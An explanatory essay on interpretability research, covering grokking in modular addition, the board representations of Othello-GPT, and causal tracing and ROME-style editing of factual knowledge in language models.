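A progress measure is a number measured inside a network that changes smoothly before the network's behaviour changes abruptly. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Boaz Barak and colleagues, who derived their measure from theory. Nanda and colleagues based theirs on the ablations, which they repeated on copies of the network saved throughout training.

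The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the scores. It measures how well the network would do using only the general method.

The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the five key frequencies are removed, which isolates memorisation. Memorised answers follow no wave pattern, so they should be spread over all the frequencies, and removing five should raise the loss only slightly. If the network has come to rely on the general method for its training examples, the excluded loss will be high.

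Together the two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually replaces its memorised answers with the general method, even on examples it already gets right, but this change doesn't show in the training or test loss. The network still fails on unseen pairs because the weights that store the remaining memorised answers interfere with its output. The test loss drops when training removes those weights.

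Accuracy can jump even when the general method grows steadily, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. In an invented example, the memorised weights add 5 points to the score of some wrong answer for a typical unseen pair. The general method adds 2 points to the correct answer after 3,000 steps, 4 after 6,000 and 6 after 9,000. Although the general method grows at a constant rate, the network is wrong at 3,000 and 6,000 steps and right at 9,000.

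The restricted loss began to fall thousands of steps before the test loss did, so the general method did not first appear at the moment of the jump. This also counts against a random search. Some changes inside the network were fast, mainly the removal of the old solution. During cleanup, the total size of the weights dropped sharply, and the weights became concentrated in the key frequencies much faster than before.

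### Why the network switches

Memorising and the general method both fit the training data, so the training loss alone gives little reason to prefer one. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, which penalises large weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. With enough examples, the general method therefore incurs a smaller penalty.

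Results with other settings fit this account. Networks that trained on 60% or more of the table generalised at once, while those that trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 steps. Without weight decay, the main network never generalised and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general method didn't form. With a modulus of 53, which gives far fewer pairs to memorise, the networks generalised only when the researchers made the weight decay five times stronger.

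Weight decay is evidently one way to bring about the switch, but perhaps not the only one. Power and colleagues used none in their run on division, and their network still grokked. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in training can have a similar effect, but they didn't test this on that network.

### The same answers by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that other networks add by a different method. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with fixed attention. (Attention sets how much a transformer takes from each input. Here it also helps to multiply the sines and cosines.) Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. The ordinary network used the clock method, but the one with fixed attention used a method they named the pizza.

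The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 0 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line nearest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a point is on. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but the midpoint of both pairs is the centre.

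The score of the correct answer should therefore shrink as the two numbers get further apart on the circle in the pizza method, but not in the clock method. Zhong and colleagues took the spread of this score among pairs with the same difference and divided it by the spread over all pairs. This ratio should be low for the pizza method, where the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to a single circle. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

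"The Clock and the Pizza" varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched between the clock and pizza methods at a fairly definite point, which depended on the network's width. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The clock method is well established for the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, but perfect accuracy on modular addition doesn't show that another network uses it. Researchers therefore need to recheck a progress measure based on the clock method before applying it to another network.

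*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract method. The paper compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. One group leaves many possible answers, but groups at several frequencies have only the correct answer in common.

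Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks over a wide range of moduli, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. They also replaced neurons with the waves that the theory prescribes, and the networks kept their accuracy. However, they don't know why networks with learned embeddings or extra layers end up with so few frequencies, when the simplest networks use every one available.

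Whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on how much detail a description has to include. The description they share is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will use, but predicting which pairs of numbers it will do worse on requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

### Beyond modular addition

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and in models other than transformers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. But it usually requires special conditions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as almost exclusive to closed domains, such as an arithmetic table with a fixed set of entries.

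Limited data is one of the conditions for grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers and gave it new examples at every step. The training and test losses fell together, so there was no grokking. When they limited theQnetwork to 700 examples, it grokked. Most language models see each piece of text roughly once, so their training is closer to the run with new examples at every step.

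The loss in that first case still fell in abrupt stages, as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. Memorisation can't have hidden the progress, because the network almost never saw the same sum twice. The explanation of grokking therefore doesn't cover every sudden gain, even in small networks. The researchers reported only losses for this task, so it is unclear whether each digit's method formed gradually or all at once.

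### Looking for the same thing in language models

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and passes each word to only a few of them. The researchers counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable. The model memorised different groups of texts at different times, and its performance on related test questions improved some time later, so the researchers did not find one delayed jump for the whole model.

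Two proposed internal measures require no test questions. One compares the sequences of experts that the model uses for different texts, and the other measures how smoothly the choice of experts changes from layer to layer. After the loss on the texts had settled, the sequences became more alike and the changes between layers became smoother. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark scores.

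This is much weaker evidence than the restricted loss. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the step at which the model began to answer them consistently, so each group was bound to show a jump at about that step. Correlations are also easy to find within a single training run, since any two quantities that change steadily will correlate. The measures also don't isolate a mechanism that produces the answers. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each copy before testing it, so the fine-tuning, rather than the original training, may have caused some of what they observed.

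Muckatira and colleagues trained small models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested them on grammar. Each test pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. They separated the tests whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase had not. On five types of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the tests with phrases from the training text before they reached it on the other tests.

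As a control, they divided the same tests at random 1,000 times. For each of the five types, the delay was significantly longer than with the random divisions in at least two of three training runs. They left out a sixth type, which showed no delay. The control rules out chance, but phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which alone could make them easier to learn.

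The measured internal changes accompany the improvement and don't clearly precede it. For instance, the difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect sentences became better at separating correct from incorrect unfamiliar sentences. Nobody has yet shown that an identified mechanism in a language model was already growing while performance stood still, as the restricted loss showed for addition.

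### How far the result carries

The work on modular addition shows that a sudden gain in accuracy can come from gradual change inside a network. A jump in a model's test scores is therefore not enough to show that the model changed abruptly. The evidence comes from tiny networks that learned a single task with a single mechanism, so it does not establish that sudden gains in large models usually come from gradual internal change.

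The measures also don't give a usable warning of the jump. To calculate the restricted loss at step 3,000, Nanda and colleagues had to know which frequencies the network would use at the end of training. They also describe a version that tries every frequency, but it still requires knowing in advance that the solution will consist of waves. They say they can't predict when the jump will come.

Many of the sudden gains that worry people appear when developers build larger models, rather than during the training of one model. A larger model is a separate network from a smaller one, and may solve a task by a mechanism that the smaller one never began to form. To apply the method used on addition, researchers would have to work out how the larger model does the task, then look for the same mechanism in copies saved earlier in its training.

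## Whether a model trained on Othello moves represents the board

Modular addition has a simple, known structure, which helped researchers recognise the method that a small network had learned. People disagree about what language models learn from text. Some think a network trained to predict the next word learns only a very long list of correlations between words. Others think it also builds an internal model of the process that produced the text, because this makes prediction easier. Fluent output doesn't show which view is right.

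Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied the question using the board game Othello, where the process that generates the sequences is fully known. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows where the players placed discs, but not the discs' current colours, which the legal moves depend on.

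A network could learn only surface statistics of Othello moves, without representing the board. If it models the game, a researcher should be able to find the board state in its activations, and changing that representation should change the moves it predicts.

### A network that receives only moves

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that B4 is next to C4. The network received no rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

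The network had not simply memorised games. Black can open with any of four moves, and the researchers trained another network without the games that opened with one of them, C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%. This doesn't rule out that the network relied on subtler surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which.

### Reading the board from the activations

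The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They used linear probes and nonlinear ones with a single hidden layer, and ran both on an untrained network as a control. They also probed a second Othello-GPT, which they had trained on about 110,000 games from human championships. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
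|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The untrained network does better because even random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred.

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, but the nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form. The comparison with the untrained network shows that the nonlinear probe can't calculate the board from the activations of just any network. But it doesn't rule out that training produces some simpler information, from which the probe calculates the colours itself.

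### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by editing it. They ran the network on part of a game and picked a square, for example one with a white disc. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black, and ran the remaining layers. Later layers tended to restore the original colour, so they repeated the edit at each of them.

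If four moves are legal on the edited board, the test takes the network's four most probable moves and counts both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong choice therefore counts as two errors. Across 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in normal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per edit, so at least 94% of the edits gave exactly the right set of moves. The network's predictions from before the edits, scored against the edited boards, averaged 2.68 errors.

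Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. After these edits, the model's predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions. This is the strongest result against the surface-statistics view, because no game in the training data could have included a move from such a board.

The researchers also edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of a predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

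### Black and white, or mine and yours

Neel Nanda, who had led the study of modular addition, found the editing method suspiciously powerful. If the network used a representation of the board, he expected a linear probe to find it and a simple edit to change it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a 2023 write-up of about 20 hours' work, he describes looking at single neurons for clues. One responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same squares with the colours reversed on even-numbered moves.

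The network predicts moves for both players, so it is more useful to represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move than whether it is black or white. The legal moves stay the same if every disc and the player to move switch to the opposite colour.

A three-move opening shows how much the labels matter. At the start, D4 and E5 hold black discs, and D5 and E4 hold white ones (letters denote rows and numbers columns). Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White plays C4, which traps D4 and turns it white. Black plays D3, which turns D4 black again. From the point of view of the player about to move, the two squares look like this:

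| After | Next to move | D5 | D5, relative | D4 | D4, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black C5 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
| White C4 | Black | Black | Mine | White | Yours |
| Black D3 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |

D5 stays black, but its relative label switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. D4 changes colour twice but is always "yours". If the network stores the relative labels, a probe can't find a fixed direction for "black".

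Knowing whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe. Let r be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when r and t are equal. A linear probe computes ar + ct + b, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

Black: a + c + b > 0 and −a − c + b > 0, which add up to b > 0

White: a − c + b < 0 and −a + c + b < 0, which add up to b < 0

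No values of a, b and c satisfy all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can compare r with t, and Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probe learned to do this.

Linear probes recovered the board state almost perfectly when they were trained only on odd moves or only on even moves. Similarly, DNA's X-ray pattern became readable once Rosalind Franklin photographed the A and B forms separately.

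Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested the idea systematically. Their accuracies were:

| Probe | Labels | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The probe on an untrained network reached at most 37% accuracy, which is worse than always answering "empty", so it is a poor control. A better comparison is the 61.8% accuracy from guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game.

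The new labels also made editing much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. These edits averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction instead erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same probe accuracies. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reproduced the probes and the near-perfect edits.

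A failed probe may therefore reflect the experimenter's choice of labels more than the network. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Researchers also disagreed beforehand about what the outcome would be. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

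Freedom to choose labels has a risk of its own, because a researcher who tries enough of them may find some that a probe can predict by accident. In this case the edits make an accident very unlikely. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers another safeguard, which is to compare the probe with a floor (what simple information in the input already predicts) and a ceiling (what the whole input could predict):

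share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. One possible floor is 61.8%, the accuracy of guessing each square's most common state given only the number of moves made. The best linear probe recovers 99% of the range between this floor and the ceiling with the relative labels, and 35% with black and white. A floor that also accounted for who placed each disc would be a harder test.

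### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a person following a game would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would require as many layers as there are moves, and the model has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Researchers who traced the calculation in 2024 found signs that it consists of many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since the new disc has probably trapped the ones beside it. The rule is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result, and it doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. The researchers' best guess was that the network learned a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact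 method.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites this research as evidence that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented. The network does compute the board with fragmented rules, but the resulting board is over 99% accurate, and the network uses it to choose moves. The fragmentation therefore doesn't count against the claim that the network represents the board, but it is a reason to expect mistakes in unusual positions, where several rules may fail together.

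The network also has a way to find legal moves without using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked at this stage, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them, so the network evidently uses both.

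### Testing for a coherent model

People use "world model" for claims of different strength. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak sense, in which researchers can decode the state of the world from the activations, from a strong one, in which the model must also use that state, be consistent and cope with new situations. The edits show that the network uses the board state, but not that it does so consistently. It might, for instance, treat the same position differently depending on the order of the moves that led to it.

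Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested consistency using only the sequences a model accepts. They first showed that checking only whether next moves are legal makes the test too easy to pass. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a model with no information about the board can pick columns at random and make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

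They proposed two tests instead. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, so if a continuation is legal in only one of those states, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

The Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests. The one trained on championship games did badly and usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same board. When the researchers forced unexpected moves into a game, the first network still played almost perfectly and the second failed immediately.

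Vafa and colleagues say that existing measures had shown the two networks performing similarly, which is not quite true of the original nonlinear probes, whose error rates were 1.7% and 9.4%. Still, few people would have predicted such a complete failure from that difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the championship network, which had learned to predict good moves rather than all legal ones. This matters less for the compression test, since a good move in a given position is good however the players reached it.

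The second setting was Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys and tested whether they had recovered the street map:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
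| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models nearly always produced valid routes, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone didn't explain the flaws in the model's map.

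The incoherence made the shortest-path model's routes easy to disrupt. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

In both settings, the models trained on random sequences did best, perhaps because random play and random driving reach many states that purposeful behaviour avoids. These models also had far more data. The random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by nearly 200 to 1, so either variety or quantity could explain the better Othello results. The Manhattan results suggest that quantity alone is not enough, because the model trained with varied traffic had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model and did no better on compression.

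### Testing whether the model transfers

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a model carries over to a new task. They invented many small tasks in which the correct answer depends only on the state, for example by giving every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1. They adapted the model to a few examples of each task, then compared its answers on other sequences. If the model generalises by board, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for sequences that lead to different boards.

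The Othello models showed only a weak tendency to do this. They had a stronger tendency to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same legal next moves.

The paper's main example is a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. Yet when the researchers adapted it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. Newton's law would have worked for both tasks, but the model apparently relied on rules of thumb that worked only for predicting positions.

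An advantage of this test over probes is that it depends only on whether two states are the same, so the choice between "black" and "mine" can't affect the result. However, adapting a model changes its weights, so a poor result may partly reflect how the researchers adapted it. The Othello result is also compatible with the edits, because a network trained to predict legal moves can compute the board as an intermediate step and still generalise by legal moves, which its training rewarded.

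### How far to extend the Othello result

The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation is about as good as any in interpretability. The network trained on random games also does fairly well on the consistency tests, but evidence that its internal model transfers to new tasks is weak.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) draws a broader conclusion, calling Othello-GPT the cleanest demonstration that language models contain world models and describing a pattern of representations "far richer than their token-level objective requires". Othello is a poor example of this pattern, because a network can hardly choose legal moves with an error rate of 0.01% without information about who owns which disc. The objective therefore required most of what the probes found. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes the more modest view that a model recovers the structure of its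 world only as far as the training data require.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines the AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work supports the view that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. The paper accepts this for Othello if "understanding" means using a representation of the board. But it distinguishes the ability to use a model one already has from the ability to acquire a new one. A person who understands Othello could quickly learn a version with slightly different rules, and none of the probes or edits tested whether Othello-GPT could.

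## Where a language model stores a fact

Othello-GPT works out a new board for every game, but a language model also relies on facts that stay the same across texts. If it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", it must have learned this in training and stored it in its weights. Researchers would like to know where, partly to understand these models and partly so that developers can correct a single mistake without retraining. In 2022 a careful series of measurements seemed to locate such facts, and the same researchers used the result to develop an editing method. Later researchers have found the same pattern in other models, but it is a much weaker guide to where to edit a given fact than it first seemed.

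### Tracing a fact through the layers

In each layer of a transformer, attention brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward block then processes each word's activations separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) measured how much each part contributes when a model recalls a fact. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of patching that corrupts the input with random noise.

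In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model should complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researcher records all the activations, and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. This obscures which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

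The researcher then repeats the corrupted run many times. Each time, they restore the clean activations at one word and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there. The effect of that internal state is

effect = P(Seattle, state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Repeating this for every word and layer gives a grid of effects.

Meng and colleagues averaged these grids over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27%. Restoring the late layers at the last word of the prompt had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The effect also peaked unexpectedly in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring layer 15 there recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points.

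The feed-forward blocks seemed to be responsible. Restoring their outputs at the last piece of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers restored ten adjacent layers at a time to get these figures, because restoring a single block had almost no effect. Tracing therefore identifies a region of the network more reliably than a particular layer.

Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one in higher layers helped about as much as before. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward blocks process the subject's name in a way the model needs for its answer.

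They concluded that these blocks store facts. They proposed that a middle block receives a representation of the subject and outputs what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers carries that output to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could hold any fact equally well. The pattern had exceptions. For instance, when the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

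### Editing the weights

If a feed-forward block stores a fact, changing its weights in the right way should change the stored fact. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats one of the block's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. The activations for a subject act as a key k, and the output Wk contains the model's stored information about that subject.

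To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method first searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix:

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

The vector u satisfies uᵀk = 1, so the new matrix maps the key k to Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For another subject with key k′, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by uᵀk′. The method uses a sample of Wikipedia text to choose u so that this product is small for typical keys and other facts change as little as possible.

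The edits worked well. On the project's website, Meng and colleagues show that a model edited this way answers as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome when asked how to get there from Berlin, and suggests places in Rome when asked what is nearby. They also tested GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert. After editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

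Meng and colleagues then edited facts at different tokens and layers. On average over many facts, the edits generalised best at the last token of the subject's name, with a peak at layer 18. They took the match with their tracing results as evidence of where the model stores facts. But both averages could peak in the middle layers even if tracing a particular fact did not help predict where to edit it.

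### Testing the link fact by fact

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing a given layer should succeed more often for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer. Hase and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a 28-layer model, using 652 CounterFact facts that it already knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

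For each fact they traced all the layers and made separate edits at nine of them. They expressed the tracing effect as a share of the probability lost to noise, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

edit success = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.95 scores 0.94 / 0.99, or about 95%.

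At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the layer alone, from the tracing effect alone, and from both:

| Predictor | Original wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% | 27.9% |
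| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% |

Once they knew which layer had been edited, the tracing effect explained only another 0.1% of the variation with the original wording.

Most of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer, since it scored above 96% on average at every other tested layer. Because nearly all edits at those layers succeeded, tracing also had little variation to predict. But success with paraphrases varied much more, and tracing still added only 2.4 points. A successful edit at layer 6 can't show that a fact is stored there if an edit at layer 17 would have worked almost as well.

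To find a kind of editing that tracing might predict better, Hase and colleagues tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and changing the model to give the true answer even when the subject was noisy, the closest to what tracing does. They also compared ROME with three other editing methods. Adding the tracing effect improved the prediction most for the noisy version, by up to 3.2 points, and by at most 0.3 points for erasure. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. The largest model they tested had 6 billion weights, and all the facts were short English statements.

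In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same weakness in a different setting. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention), then edited those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. Random heads did much worse with the same editing method, which looked like a good control. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads, random sets of 16 often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as adjusting the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The experiment tested truthfulness in general, so it doesn't show where a model stores a particular fact.

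These results don't weaken the evidence from the Othello edits in the same way. The linear edits there added a direction that a probe had already identified, whereas ROME searches for any output that produces the desired answer. Such a search can succeed at many locations, whether or not the model normally stores the fact there.

### Three explanations

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact as the model processes a sentence, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer, so the best place to intervene need not be where the information normally enters.

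If tracing located the weights that hold a fact, rewording the sentence shouldn't move the result much. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. These results do poorly on Regnault's test, which says that readings should agree when conditions vary in ways that don't matter. However, they offer the example as an illustration of their software and tried only a few sentences.

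Another possibility is that the model spreads each fact over many layers, so that almost any edit changes part of it. This fits the fact that several blocks have to be restored at once. To test it, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If spreading were the whole explanation, tracing should have predicted edit success better for these facts, but it added only 0.2 points. Spreading may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't seem to be all of it.

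The remaining explanation is that an edit overrides the old fact without removing it. Each layer adds to the activations that later layers receive, so a strong enough signal from one layer could outweigh the original information, whichever layer that information comes from. Only this explanation implies that the old fact should still be recoverable from the edited model.

### Recovering the old answer

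Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They edited three models with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that can change thousands of facts at once. They then trained a mask, a list of positions in the edited weight matrix to set to zero, so that the model would prefer the original answers again. A single mask had to work for many edits. After training it on 3,000 facts, they applied it to edits of other facts.

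| Model | ROME edits reversed | MEMIT edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 | 68% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer to zero. Because it made no other changes and was not trained on the test facts, it is unlikely to have supplied the old answers itself.

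An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is more probable than the new one, which could happen if the mask only damaged the new answer without restoring the old one. Holmov and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model's top prediction matched the original model's. It did in 60% to 78% of the test cases, so the old behaviour had returned in most of them.

They attribute the success of edits to attention. The edited block sends out an unusually strong signal, later layers give it too much weight, and the old fact has little influence on the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.045 before a ROME edit, and the false answer had an average probability of 0.87 after it. A forum post, *But is it really in Rome*, describes something similar in the original example. When the Eiffel Tower comes up, the edited model is more likely to mention Rome than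 the unedited model was to mention Paris.

An example from Benz and colleagues also suggests that a model processes an edited fact differently from the original. They converted each layer's activations into predictions for the next word. When GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", words connected with South Africa first appeared among the top ten predictions at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24.

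This evidence favours the view that edits override facts without erasing them. It also supports the claim that tracing and editing answer different questions, because researchers can override a fact without knowing where it is stored. The evidence doesn't show where the original fact is stored. The old answer may come from layers that the edit didn't change, or from what remains of the original weights in the edited layer. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to remove knowledge from a model, because the model can stop giving an answer that it still contains.

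### What tracing is still good for

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing helped identify the kind of block and the word at which editing works best on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right, and found that tracing effects also peaked at the last piece of the subject's name, in the feed-forward blocks of the early-to-middle layers. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in a range that overlapped with the traced one but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying out edits and measuring the results.

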